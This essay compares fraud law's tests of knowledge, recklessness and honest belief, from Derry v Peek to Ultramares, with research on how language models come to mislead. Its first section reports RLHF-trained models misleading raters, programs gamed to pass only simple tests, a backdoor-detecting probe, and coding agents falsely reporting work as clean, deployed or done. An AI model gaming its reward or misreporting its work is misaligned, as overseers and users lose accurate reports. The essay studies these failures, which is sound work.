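# Scienter, recklessness and willful blindness as models for AI deception standards

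## How models come to mislead, and what fraud law asks about a speaker's mind

Scienter is the guilty state of mind that fraud requires. A false statement is not fraud, even if the listener loses money by believing it, unless the speaker knew it was false or, in most courts, was reckless about its truth. Much of the case law therefore concerns conduct between lying and honest error, where speakers did not care whether they were right or deliberately avoided finding out.

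Researchers who test large language models have a similar sorting problem. Developers train many of these text-producing programs partly on human judgements of their output. A trained model may produce a false statement in a form that people are likely to accept, and it is often unclear what in the model, if anything, corresponds to a speaker's knowledge. "Model belief" here means what a model treats as true, with no implication about consciousness. Researchers estimate it from the model's answers, probabilities, internal activity or actions.

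### Training on approval

Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. People's preferences serve as a stand-in, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls "the proxy signal we use to tune our models". The procedure usually starts with a model that has already learned to imitate human-written examples. Human raters assess the model's outputs, often by picking the better of two. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements, then adjust the first model so that its outputs score highly with the reward model.

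*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three easily confused quantities. $R^*$ stands for what the developers want, such as a correct program. $R^{\text{human}}$ is the verdict of a rater with limited time, and $R^{\text{train}}$ is the automatic score used in training. Training raises $R^{\text{train}}$, but it raises $R^*$ only as far as the two agree. They diverge in fairly predictable places, because hurried raters overlook subtle errors and tend to approve answers that are assertive, flattering or long. A wrong answer that convinces the rater gets the same reward as a right one, so training will favour the wrong answer where it is easier to produce.

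Their programming experiment makes the gap concrete. In a pilot study, raters checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own. Wen and colleagues built a training reward to match: a program scored 1 if it passed the two simplest tests available for the problem and 0 otherwise, although the benchmark held 34 tests per problem on average. A program that handles the easy inputs and breaks on the hard ones therefore earns full marks. (How far this misled real raters is a matter for the experiments discussed later.)

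The problem is older than today's language models. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was meant to learn to grasp objects from people's choices between pairs of short video clips. Instead, it learned to hold its hand in front of the object, where from the camera's angle it looked like a grasp. The researchers dealt with this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the raters judge depth.

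### Three origins of a false output

A model can produce the same false sentence for different reasons. In the most familiar case, the model represents the truth and its output contradicts it. A language model scores the possible next words and then, in many settings, picks among them partly at random. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, points out that a model may score the truthful answer highest and still produce the false one by chance. Even in this case, then, a single false output does not establish that the model scored the falsehood highest, let alone that it did so because misleading somebody brought an advantage.

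A model may also give a fluent answer when nothing in its training or input indicates whether that answer is true or false. Researchers usually call this hallucination and distinguish it from deception. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) does so because a hallucinating model gains nothing from the listener's response. RLHF blurs this distinction, since a confident guess that pleases a rater earns reward.

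The remaining origin is a misleading habit that training selected without the model representing anything as false. The robot hand is a plausible case, because training needed only to favour movements that looked like a grasp, and nothing required the robot to represent the difference between seeming to grasp and grasping. Wen and colleagues call misleading behaviour that developers did not intend "U-Sophistry", a term that leaves open what the model represents. They tested a probe, a classifier that reads a model's internal activity, which had proved almost perfect at detecting a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared. On models that RLHF had made more misleading, the probe did no better than chance. This result is consistent with a habit that involves no internal record of falsity, but equally consistent with a different kind of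 record that this probe could not detect.

Shkolnikov offers a thought experiment about output without any such inner cause. A program flips coins to complete two sentences, one about whether it will trade on insider information and one about whether it will admit this to the user. In a quarter of runs, its output states that it will trade and conceal the trade. This looks like deceit, but nothing in the program selects concealment for its effect on anyone. A trained habit is different because training kept it for working on raters, so its effect on their beliefs helps explain why the behaviour exists. That explanation lies in the model's history, though, and possibly not in its state when it produces the sentence. Fraud law has little experience with such speakers, because liability depends on the speaker's state of mind at the time of speaking.

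### The elements of fraud

A claimant who sues for fraud has to prove, in outline, five things:

1. The defendant made a false statement.
2. The defendant had the required state of mind about its falsity.
3. The defendant intended the claimant to rely on it.
4. The claimant did rely on it.
5. The claimant suffered loss as a result.

English courts call this wrong the tort of deceit. HSF Kramer's *Court of Appeal confirms mental element of deceit* (2013) reports much the same list from *Eco 3 Capital v Ludsin*, with reliance and loss as a single ingredient. The Massachusetts jury instruction *Intentional Misrepresentation or Fraud* (2024) adds that the fact must have been important to the claimant's decision and the reliance reasonable, and it counts a misleading half-truth as a false statement.

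California's version of the second element, set out in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1900. Intentional Misrepresentation* (2024), requires that the defendant knew the statement was false or made it "recklessly and without regard for its truth". Under the Massachusetts instruction, jurors must infer the defendant's knowledge from actions, words and surrounding circumstances, and the claimant needs to show only that each element is more likely true than not.

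The third element requires less than its name may suggest. The speaker need only have meant the listener to act on the statement. The Court of Appeal found no separate requirement of an "intention to deceive", and Massachusetts jurors need not find such an intention either. Philosophers tend to require more. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) reports the standard view that to deceive is to cause a false belief intentionally, so a speaker who misleads by accident has not deceived anyone.

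### From purpose down to strict liability

Lawyers rank states of mind by how blameworthy they are. The standard American ranking comes from the Model Penal Code of 1962, a model criminal statute that many states have drawn on. UMKC School of Law's *Model Penal Code* selection gives the definitions, which apply to false statements roughly as follows.

| State of mind | The Code's test | A speaker who makes a false statement |
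|---|---|---|
| Purpose | It is the person's conscious object to cause the result | wants the listener to believe the falsehood |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that the fact exists, or practically certain that the result will follow | is aware that the statement is false, whatever the motive |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | is aware that it may well be false and makes it anyway |
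| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk and is not | fails to notice a risk that a reasonable speaker would have noticed |

Strict liability sits below all four and requires no guilty state of mind. The Code calls it absolute liability and limits it to minor violations and to offences under other statutes where the legislature plainly intended it.

The largest difference in the ranking is between recklessness and negligence, because only the reckless person is aware of the risk. The law compares a negligent person with someone who would have been aware of it. Foster (2021), in *Mens Rea*, an overview for the US Congress, therefore warns that "state of mind" is an imprecise label for negligence, which may not be mental at all. According to *Borden v. United States* (2021), as reported in the ALI Adviser's *U.S. Supreme Court Cites Model Penal Code*, recklessness ranks below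 knowledge because it involves too little concern about a risk, while knowledge involves a deliberate choice made with full awareness of the harm.

Fraud requires a mental state in the upper part of this scale. Knowing that a statement is false is enough, and in most courts so is recklessness about whether it is true. An honest belief in the statement defeats the claim, a rule that English law traces to *Derry v Peek* (1889). A person who honestly believed a false statement but had no reasonable ground for it may still face a claim for negligent misrepresentation, which Justia's *CACI No. 1903. Negligent Misrepresentation* describes for California.

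Courts define these mental states differently. Fraud cases often describe recklessness as not caring whether a statement is true, which differs slightly from consciously running a risk. The Massachusetts instruction is broader, allowing jurors to find recklessness in a speaker who believed the statement but could easily have discovered the truth. Many other courts would call that negligence. Willful blindness, where someone believes that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoids confirming it, has no separate row in the table; courts generally treat it as a way to prove knowledge.

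### One false report, five versions

One example can be used to compare these standards. A coding assistant, which is a language model that can edit files and run commands, has finished a piece of work. The code comes with tests, which are short programs that run the code and check its results against the expected ones. A log records what happened when the tests ran. The assistant tells a rater that all the tests pass, but one of them fails.

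- Version A: the assistant has read the log that shows the failure.
- Version B: it never ran the tests.
- Version C: it saw a sign that a test probably fails, could have looked at the log cheaply, and declined to.
- Version D: it ran the wrong test file, which a routine check would have shown.
- Version E: the test tool itself wrongly reported success.

"Read" and "saw" mean only that the text was in the model's input. The rater receives the same sentence in every version, and so cannot tell from it which version occurred.

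Reports of this kind are common in ordinary use. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 work reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37.24%). In one case, an agent filtered a code checker's output down to a line showing that 236 files had been checked, then announced "All clean"; a later check found a formatting error. In another, an agent reported that a new fix was "deployed and healthy" based on a status result for an older version. The bad claim often appeared alongside real work. For example, an agent that had passed 225 tests reported "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong place.

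Yang and colleagues label a claim unfaithful if the agent's records contradict it or if it goes beyond what the records establish. They do not apply the label just because a test is absent. They assign it by comparing a report with its evidence, so it does not show what the model represented when it wrote the report.

### Allocating blame and classifying behaviour

A court would have its own reasons for telling the five versions apart, because it has to decide who bears a loss or, in a criminal case, whom to punish. Massachusetts jurors who find fraud award the difference between what the claimant received and what the claimant would have received had the statement been true. They may not add anything as punishment. Criminal law needs a blameworthy person, so harm from an AI system can leave victims but nobody obvious to punish, as Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* observes.

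The state of mind that the law requires also reflects a choice about which mistakes to tolerate. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court had to decide what a speaker must understand before a state may punish threats. Ignoring the speaker's understanding would have deterred people from lawful speech, while requiring purpose would have made dangerous threats harder to prosecute. The Court chose recklessness to balance these two risks.

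Researchers classify model behaviour so that they can count it, predict it or train it away, and the distinctions that matter for those purposes differ from the ones that matter in court. Most courts accept either knowledge or recklessness as sufficient for fraud, so a claimant who proves that the speaker had one or the other may not need to show which. A developer does need to know which, because a model that internally represents a failure but reports success probably needs a different fix from one that reports success without checking. Reliance and loss matter much less to the developer. If an alert rater rejects a false report, nobody has a claim in fraud, but the report is still evidence about the model.

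Researchers define deception differently depending on how they plan to use the definition. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) defines it as a misrepresentation that can bring about some behaviour in the recipient, typically to the deceiver's benefit. It deliberately leaves out intent because the field has not settled whether it is useful to attribute intentions to language models. Shkolnikov accepts broad behavioural definitions for classifying risks but finds them too coarse to explain why a model produced a given output. Shkolnikov defines deceit more narrowly, requiring that the output misrepresent information known by the system and that the system intend to mislead. The coin-flipping program can never meet that test, whereas a definition based on outcomes alone would count it as deceptive in a quarter of its runs. Applying the stricter definition requires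 evidence about what caused an output, which the output alone cannot provide.

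## Court decisions on knowledge and honest belief

The rule that an honest belief defeats a claim of fraud comes from *Derry v. Peek* (1889), a decision of the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom. In February 1883 the directors of the Plymouth, Devonport and District Tramways Company issued a prospectus for its shares. According to the prospectus, a special Act of Parliament gave the company the right to use steam power instead of horses, which the directors expected to save a good deal of money. The Act allowed steam only with the consent of the Board of Trade, the government department that supervised tramways. Sir Henry Peek bought shares. The Board then refused its consent except on certain parts of the line, the company collapsed, and in 1885 Peek sued five directors for deceit.

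### Carelessness and fraud

The trial judge, Mr Justice Stirling, heard the directors give evidence, believed them and dismissed the claim. The Court of Appeal reversed his decision without finding that the directors had disbelieved their own prospectus. Lord Justice Cotton started from the usual formula, under which deceit includes a false statement made "recklessly, or without care whether it is true or false". He took those words to mean that the speaker had no reasonable ground for believing the statement. On that reading, a director who sincerely believed a false statement would be liable if a court thought the belief unreasonable. Peek's lawyers conceded that one of the five directors, Moore, could lose only on this basis. Moore had relied on the company's solicitors, who led the board to understand that everything was in order for the use of steam power.

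All five judges in the House of Lords voted to restore Stirling's decision. Lord Herschell, who gave the main speech, objected that Cotton had confused not caring whether a statement is true with being careless in checking it. He reasoned that someone who does not care has no real belief in the statement, while someone who checks it carelessly may believe it completely. In the earlier cases, Herschell found no suggestion of Cotton's rule before 1867. In one older case, jurors had cleared a bank's directors of fraud but thought them grossly negligent, and the court had refused to hold them liable for the negligence.

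The judges also considered how Cotton's rule would affect honest people. Lord Bramwell thought it would be "disastrous" if listeners had a right to hear only true statements, since a speaker could then be liable for a mistake that anyone might have made. Herschell had more sympathy for investors and thought there was much to be said for making careless prospectuses unlawful, but he wanted Parliament to do it openly rather than have the courts stretch the meaning of fraud.

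Herschell then set out three ways of proving fraud, by showing that the speaker made the false statement knowingly, without belief in its truth, or "recklessly, careless whether it be true or false". He thought that these probably came down to a single test, whether the speaker honestly believed the statement. A speaker who knows that the statement is false does not believe it. A speaker who is careless about the truth in this sense has no real belief in it either, so recklessness (the subject of the next section) is one way of speaking without belief.

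A claimant therefore has to prove that the speaker did not believe the false statement, but need not prove that the speaker believed it was false. A liar believes the statement is false, while an indifferent speaker has no belief either way. Neither believes it is true, so both commit fraud if the other elements are present. A careless speaker who believes the statement on poor grounds does not commit fraud.

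A researcher applying Herschell's test to a language model would not need to find an internal record that the statement was false, which is hard to find in a model with a misleading habit. But the test assumes the speaker is capable of belief. Applied literally, it would cover every false output of a system with no beliefs, including those of Shkolnikov's coin-flipping program.

Most of the directors had known that the Board's consent was required. One of them, a barrister named Wilde, thought the Board had in practice already agreed, since it had seen the plans for steam and not objected. William Derry knew that the Act required consent but testified that he did not think of it when the prospectus went out. Bramwell accepted that the directors knew the truth and therefore knew that what they said was untrue. He still found no fraud, because a person can know something without having it in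 mind when speaking, or can have it in mind but see no use in mentioning it. Herschell also found no fraud, because he concluded that the directors honestly thought the prospectus a fair account of the company's rights. On either view, the information a speaker has does not settle what the speaker believed when making the statement. Similarly, the fact that a coding assistant's input contains a log of a failed test does not show that the model used the log.

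### A state of mind as a fact

According to Herschell, asserting something without believing it is fraudulent even if the speaker does not know that it is false, because a person who makes a statement for someone else to act on also vouches for believing it. The listener assumes at least that belief, so a speaker who lacks it has misrepresented their own state of mind.

That reasoning works only if a person can misrepresent a state of mind. The Court of Appeal had already held that this is possible in *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885). A company's directors issued a circular inviting the public to lend it money to finish alterations to its buildings, buy horses and vans, and develop the supply of fish, when they actually needed the money to pay pressing debts. Their lawyers argued that the circular stated an intention, and that nobody commits deceit merely by failing to carry out an intention.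 Lord Justice Bowen replied that what a man intends is "as much a fact as the state of his digestion". Intentions are hard to prove, but a statement about one is true or false when the speaker makes it. The directors were liable for misstating the purpose they had at the time, which is different from changing their plans later.

The directors sincerely believed in the business and had put their own money into it, but this was no defence. Lord Justice Cotton accepted that they expected the company to do well and repay the loan. That was a belief about the company's prospects, while the false statement concerned the use of the money. A belief protects a speaker only if it is a belief in what the speaker said. By the same reasoning, an AI assistant with good reason to expect its code to work would not, for that reason alone, have an honest belief that the tests had passed.

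### Honest belief from bad reasoning

In the slander case *Horrocks v Lowe*, the House of Lords considered a speaker who had very bad reasons for what he said. Peter Lowe, a Labour alderman in Bolton, gave a speech at a council meeting in 1969 attacking Robert Horrocks, a Conservative councillor, over a costly muddle about land that Horrocks's company had sold to the council. English law gives such speakers a defence called qualified privilege, which fails if they acted with malice. The trial judge found that Lowe believed everything he said but had shown "gross and unreasoning prejudice". He held that this amounted to malice and awarded Horrocks £400.

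Lowe won on appeal, and the House of Lords upheld the result in *Horrocks v Lowe* (1974). He had not used the meeting for an improper purpose, so his positive belief in what he said was enough to protect him. In the central passage of his speech, quoted in Alexi's *What is the test for recklessness with the truth?*, Lord Diplock said that a speaker who does not consider or care whether a statement is true is treated the same as one who knows it to be false. He added that this was so in "other branches of the law". But carelessness, impulsiveness or irrationality in arriving at a belief is not the same as indifference to the truth.

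Diplock reasoned, in a passage that the Court of Appeal quoted in *Greenstein v Campaign Against Antisemitism* (2021), that people rarely reach their beliefs by logical deduction from a careful search for evidence. They follow prejudice and intuition, jump to conclusions, and fail to see the force of contrary facts. Few speakers would have honest beliefs if only well-reasoned ones counted. The High Court of Australia took the same view in 2002, when it held that neither irrationality nor prejudice amounts to malice.

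*Horrocks* concerns qualified privilege, which exists partly to let people speak freely on matters of public interest, so a court has more reason to forgive a prejudiced speaker there than in a fraud case. Its account of belief still fits *Derry* closely, because both cases separate whether a person holds a belief from how well they reasoned. A model that reasons badly about the evidence and reports the wrong conclusion would be in Lowe's position, provided that the reasoning actually produced the report.

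### Proving what a speaker believed

If someone can reason badly and still be honest, a liar can always claim to have reasoned badly. An argument by an earlier judge, Lord Chelmsford, would have ruled out this excuse. He held that the only way to test whether a belief was honest is to examine its grounds, so an untrue statement that rests on no reasonable grounds may fairly count as deceit. Herschell agreed about the test but rejected the conclusion, which he thought confused evidence of fraud with fraud itself.

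Under Herschell's approach, the weaker the grounds for a belief, the harder it is to accept that anyone held it. Sometimes the absence of grounds alone will persuade a court that the speaker is lying about holding the belief. Herschell said the same of a speaker who had deliberately avoided inquiring, conduct that courts now discuss as willful blindness. But if the court is convinced that the speaker did hold the baseless belief, the fraud claim fails, whereas it would succeed under Chelmsford's approach.

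A court cannot observe a speaker's state of mind, so it has to infer it from the circumstances. In *Edgington*, the board adopted the circular at a meeting that all the directors attended and at which they considered the company's finances. The company owed £5,000 to its bankers, another £5,000 to a second lender, and large sums to tradesmen. It also had to find £3,500 in mortgage instalments or face a demand for the whole £21,500. Lord Justice Fry concluded that the directors must have discussed the need to raise money and that they knew what it was for. Their answers under cross-examination also counted against them. Lord Justice Bowen relied on those answers alone but did not go as far as Fry. He said only that the directors had misstated their purpose so recklessly that the law counted it as fraud. The Court of Appeal did not need to resolve the disagreement, because either finding made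 the directors liable.

The evidence in *Derry* was thinner. Lord Halsbury, who joined the decision with some reluctance, would have liked to hear from the person who drafted the prospectus and to know what discussions had led the directors to feature steam so prominently. The judges had to rely mainly on the directors' testimony, which they tested in several ways.

One was motive. All the directors except Wilde had improperly accepted money from the company's promoters, the people who were setting it up, and so had a reason to publish whatever the promoters wanted. Herschell said that this inclined him to judge them severely. However, Wilde had approved the same statement without any such payment, which made an innocent explanation more likely. Bramwell added that the truth would have served the directors just as well. They could have mentioned the Board's consent, said that they expected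 to get it, and probably sold the same shares. (Motive matters here only as a clue to belief. Once a claimant has proved fraud, the speaker's motive makes no difference.)

Peek's lawyers also said that one director had contradicted himself, testifying first that the Board could not refuse consent if the company met its reasonable requirements, and then that it had an absolute right to refuse. Herschell read the director's evidence as a whole and thought the director had really, though mistakenly, assumed that the Board would consent.

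Finally, he asked whether a reasonable man in the directors' position, with the information they had, might well have believed what they claimed to believe. General Hutchinson, who reported to the Board of Trade on the tramway, obviously knew the terms of the Act, yet he too had written that it gave the company authority to use mechanical power on all its lines. Hutchinson had no shares to sell, so his description made the directors' version look more like a natural slip. The reasonable man's view served only as evidence of what the directors probably thought, and they did not have to meet his standard of care.

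If honest people often reason badly, as Diplock held, then bad reasoning is weaker evidence of dishonesty. *Greenstein* concerned an article that cited a man's decades-old convictions as a reason to doubt his word, including some that had nothing to do with dishonesty. The man argued that only spite could explain why the publisher had included those. The Court of Appeal agreed that, logically, the unrelated offences did not show a tendency to lie. But people often believe things that do not follow, and the author had openly stated the view that the convictions were relevant. A claimant must put forward facts that fit malice better than they fit its absence, and the article's poor logic did not meet that requirement.

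This method is harder to apply to a language model because, as Herschell acknowledged, it draws on "our own experience of the ways of men". Judges know roughly which mistakes an honest person makes, so they can recognise a claim of ignorance that is too convenient to be true. Models make mistakes that few people would make, sometimes alongside work that few people could do, so the absurdity of a claim is much weaker evidence that the model did not believe it. However, researchers can run tests that no court can run on a human witness, such as repeating the same situation many times with one detail changed. Later sections describe what those experiments can establish.

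### Opinions and the grounds they imply

Putting "I believe" in front of a statement changes what the speaker is vouching for. The US Supreme Court explained how much in *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, which provided pharmacy services to nursing-home residents, had said in a registration statement that it believed its contracts complied with the law. US law generally requires a company to file this disclosure document before it sells securities to the public. The federal government later sued Omnicare, alleging that payments it received from drug manufacturers were illegal kickbacks.

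Pension funds that had bought the shares sued under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which covers untrue statements of important facts and omissions that make a statement misleading. Buyers do not have to prove intent to deceive, and the funds stated expressly that they were not alleging fraud.

Justice Kagan, writing for the Court, began with untrue statements. In her example, a chief executive announces that her company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market. The statement is false if a competitor released a higher-resolution television a month ago, even if she does not know it. If she says instead that she believes they have the highest resolution, the statement is true, because she does believe it. It would be untrue if she knew that her televisions came second, which is the rule in *Edgington*. It could also be untrue because of a factual claim within it, for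 example if she gave as her reason a patented technology that the company did not use. Neither possibility helped the funds, because they accepted that Omnicare's opinion was sincere and the two sentences contained no separate factual claim.

The US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion can still mislead by omission, because a reasonable investor may take it to imply something about how the speaker formed it. The Court rejected Omnicare's argument that such an opinion tells the listener only what the speaker thinks. If a company says it believes its conduct is lawful, investors are likely to assume that it has made some meaningful legal inquiry. The company may therefore mislead them, even if its belief is sincere, when it never consulted a lawyer, when its own lawyers advised otherwise, or when it knows that the federal government takes the opposite view.

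The Court limited this by noting that investors do not expect every fact to support an opinion, so a company may leave out some contrary evidence without misleading them. Investors also read an opinion together with the warnings around it, and Omnicare had placed warnings near both sentences. The funds alleged that one of Omnicare's lawyers had said a particular contract carried a heightened risk of liability. The Court sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether the complaint identified an important omitted fact of this kind, and whether leaving it out was misleading in context.

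The opinion thus separates two things a listener learns from a statement: the conclusion and the kind of support it has. A coding assistant that wrote "I believe all the tests pass" without running them could be accurately reporting its best estimate and still mislead the rater about the basis for that estimate. Whether it did depends on what a reasonable reader would infer from such a report, not on the assistant's own state.

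### Liability without dishonesty

Speakers who are honest but careless are not liable for fraud, and for decades after *Derry v Peek* they were usually not liable at all unless they had broken a contract or a special duty. The case digest *Derry v Peek* includes a 1950 decision in which an investor who relied on carelessly prepared company accounts recovered nothing.

The change came with *Hedley Byrne v Heller*, which the House of Lords decided in 1963. An advertising agency that would be personally liable for a client's advertising costs asked the client's bank for a financial reference. The bank gave a careless one, and the agency lost money. The judges held that a speaker can owe a duty of care if he takes responsibility for an answer and knows that someone will reasonably rely on his skill. The bank still won because it had expressly given the reference "without responsibility".

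The duty is narrower than a general duty to speak carefully. In the Privy Council's *The Mutual Life and Citizen's Assurance Company limited v Clive Raleigh Evatt* (1970), an appeal from Australia, an investor asked an insurance company about an associated business and received incorrect advice. A majority rejected his claim because the insurer was not in the business of giving such advice.

For contracts in England and Wales, Parliament went further in the *Misrepresentation Act 1967*. Section 2(1) applies when one party makes a false statement and the other enters into the contract because of it and suffers a loss. If the speaker would have had to pay damages had the statement been fraudulent, the speaker must pay them even without fraud. The speaker can avoid this only by proving that they had reasonable grounds to believe the statement and did believe it up to the time of the contract.

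Under this section, unlike under *Derry*, an honest belief is not enough without reasonable grounds, and the claimant does not have to prove what was in the speaker's mind. According to the annotations on PacLII, an online collection of legal materials, courts follow a 1991 decision and measure damages as they would for fraud, so a careless party may have to pay as much as a dishonest one. The section would not have given Peek a claim against the directors, however, because it covers only statements by the other party to the contract, and Peek's contract for the shares was with the company.

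Moving the burden of proof also changes who needs good records. A claimant in deceit has to find evidence of what the speaker thought. Under section 2(1), a speaker who cannot show what supported the statement will lose even if they made it in good faith.

A party who made a false statement but had reasonable grounds to believe it has made an innocent misrepresentation. The other side can often still undo the contract, which is called rescission, and honesty is no defence. Under section 2(2), the court may instead keep the contract in force and award damages if that would be fairer, considering how serious the misrepresentation was and what each side stands to lose.

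US consumer law starts from the listener. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal agency that polices unfair and deceptive trade practices, explained its approach in a letter to Congress that became its policy statement on deception. According to the FTC (1983), a practice is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

1. A representation, omission or practice is likely to mislead the consumer.
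2. The consumer is acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer buys or does.

None of these conditions refers to the seller's knowledge or intent, and the agency does not have to show that anyone was actually deceived. The standard is therefore objective, meaning that it depends on conduct or effect and not on what the speaker believed. Two commissioners dissented from the statement, but it has lasted. According to Fair's (2019) outline of advertising law, the FTC attached the statement to a decision in 1984, and a federal appeals court cited it with approval in 1992.

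The FTC's standard depends mostly on how a reasonable consumer would interpret an advertisement. A seller is not responsible for every odd misunderstanding, such as the statement's example of the few people who might think all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But the FTC considers an advertisement's overall impression, so accurate small print may not correct a false headline if reasonable people would read only the headline. If a seller targets a particular group, the agency considers how an ordinary member of that group would react. It would judge an advertisement offering a cure to terminally ill people by its effect on them, and an advertisement aimed at doctors in light of what doctors know.

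The seller's state of mind still matters in two situations. The agency presumes that a false claim was material if the seller knew, or should have known, that it was false. A claim phrased as an opinion is open to challenge if the seller did not honestly hold that opinion, or if the claim misrepresents the basis for it.

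## Court decisions on recklessness as to truth

Lord Herschell treated recklessness as one way of speaking without belief. Later courts and legislatures applied the word "reckless" to speakers in quite different states of mind. Some of these speakers believe their statement but overstate their certainty, while others make it despite seriously doubting it. Under the broadest tests, a speaker can be reckless about a danger they never considered.

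### Confidence and grounds

Many American courts start from section 526 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of the law of civil wrongs by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under section 526, someone who makes a false statement does so fraudulently if they:

- (a) know or believe that the matter is otherwise;
- (b) lack the confidence in the statement's accuracy that they state or imply; or
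- (c) know that they lack the basis for the statement that they state or imply.

Limb (a) covers the ordinary liar. For the other two, suppose a homeowner tells a buyer that the roof is definitely sound, and it leaks. If the owner thought it was probably sound but had real doubts, limb (b) applies, because the owner claimed more confidence than they had. If the owner was sure about the roof but added that a builder had just inspected it, when nobody had, limb (c) applies.

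In both versions, the owner did not know about the leak and believed, on balance, that the roof was sound. The owner could have made that mistake in good faith, but misrepresented how sure they were or what checks they had made. Herschell had reasoned that a speaker vouches for believing the statement, and section 526 extends this to how strongly the speaker believes it and on what grounds. According to the official commentary, a claim to know something implies firm conviction, so a person who asserts as known what they merely believe, while recognising that they may be wrong, commits fraud if the statement is false.

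The outcome therefore depends on the wording as well as the state of mind. An owner with the same thoughts who said "I think the roof is sound, but I haven't had it checked" would be honest. A speaker who mistakes poor grounds for good ones, and conveys no more confidence than they have, falls outside all three limbs, so carelessness alone is not fraud.

### A certificate without a check behind it

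An auditor's certificate is useful mainly because it implies that somebody has checked the accounts. In *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche*, a decision of New York's highest court, Cardozo (1931) considered the consequences when nobody has. The accounting firm Touche, Niven & Co. had certified a balance sheet for Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer, showing a net worth of just over $1 million. The firm supplied 32 numbered copies, knowing that Stern would show them to lenders. In fact, Stern was insolvent. Ultramares lent it money relying on a certificate, and lost money when Stern went bankrupt in January 1925.

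The largest fabrication was a crude ledger entry of $706,843 for sales that had never happened. An employee of the importer added it after a junior accountant named Siess had updated the ledger and totaled the December accounts receivable at $644,758. Siess saw the new entry and included it, supposing that it would be verified later. A jury could find from the evidence that it never was. The entry had no support in the company's journal, and the seventeen invoices behind it lacked shipping numbers and customers' order numbers.

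A jury had awarded Ultramares $187,576.32 for negligence. Cardozo's court set the award aside, fearing that accountants would otherwise be liable to an unlimited class of strangers for "a thoughtless slip or blunder". But it ordered a new trial on the fraud claim, which the trial judge had dismissed without putting it to the jury.

The certificate contained two statements, and Cardozo treated them differently. The firm certified as a fact that the balance sheet agreed with the company's accounts, and gave its opinion that the balance sheet presented a true view of the company's finances. An honest belief would protect the opinion, although the grounds for an opinion may be "so flimsy" that a jury concludes there was no genuine belief behind it. As in *Derry*, carelessness is only evidence that the belief was not genuine. Believing the statement of fact would not protect the auditors if it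 was false, because they had presented it as something they knew, and Cardozo counted "the pretense of knowledge when knowledge there is none" as fraud.

On this point Cardozo's rule is stricter than limb (c) of section 526, which applies only to speakers who know that they lack the basis they claim. An auditor who mistakenly believed that a colleague had checked the entry would not be liable under limb (c), but would be liable under Cardozo's wording, because accountants by the nature of their work "profess to speak with knowledge".

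The firm replied that it had examined a sample of about 200 invoices, and that a clean sample is a fair guide to the rest. Cardozo accepted this for accounts entered in the usual way, but not for an entry added after the ledger was complete. The auditors needed to find out whether those accounts existed, and they did not claim that their sample included any of the seventeen invoices. A report can therefore rest on substantial checking and still assert something that nobody checked. The same court restated the rule in *State St. Trust Co. v. Ernst* (1938), listing a false claim of knowledge, a reckless misstatement and a baseless opinion as separate grounds for liability.

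### Serious doubts

For defamation of public officials, the US Supreme Court chose a test that protects speakers much more. Phil St. Amant, a candidate for office in Louisiana, gave a televised speech in which he read a union member's answers to his questions. The answers falsely linked a deputy sheriff, Herman Thompson, to payments from a union leader. St. Amant had no personal knowledge of Thompson's conduct, had not checked the story with others at the union, and wrongly assumed he was not responsible for words he only quoted. The Louisiana Supreme Court considered this reckless.

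In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), the US Supreme Court reversed a defamation judgment won by a public official. It held that to prove recklessness, an official must show that the speaker "in fact entertained serious doubts" about the truth of the statement. Failing to investigate is not enough, even if a prudent person would have investigated. Justice White, writing for the Court, admitted that this test could reward ignorance, since people who ask no questions have fewer doubts, but he accepted that risk to protect discussion of public affairs.

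Under White's opinion, speakers cannot escape liability simply by swearing that they had no doubts. A jury may disbelieve that testimony if the speaker made the story up, relied entirely on an anonymous telephone call, or repeated something wildly improbable. Making up a story undermines the speaker's denial because people generally know when they are inventing. A language model can generate a name or date with no source behind it, but showing that anything in the model registers the lack of a source requires separate evidence.

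The Model Penal Code's test of conscious disregard, in section 2.02(2)(c), also requires awareness of the risk. It adds an objective test, because the risk must be unjustifiable and disregarding it must be a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave in that situation. Someone who shouts that a bridge is about to collapse, while thinking it only fairly likely, is aware that the warning may be false, but few people would call the risk of a false alarm unjustifiable. Limb (b) of section 526 has no such balancing, so a speaker who overstates their confidence for a good reason still meets it, though the other elements of fraud may be missing.

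### Extreme carelessness in securities cases

Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 is the main federal provision against fraud in the trading of shares. In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), customers of a small Chicago brokerage had given its president money for investment accounts that did not exist. They sued the brokerage's auditors for failing to discover that he let nobody else open his mail, which had helped hide the scheme. The customers alleged negligence and disclaimed any allegation of fraud. The US Supreme Court held that negligence was not enough and that investors who sue for damages under section 10(b) must prove scienter, which it defined as "a mental state embracing intent to deceive, manipulate, or defraud". In footnote 12, the Court left open whether recklessness might sometimes be enough.

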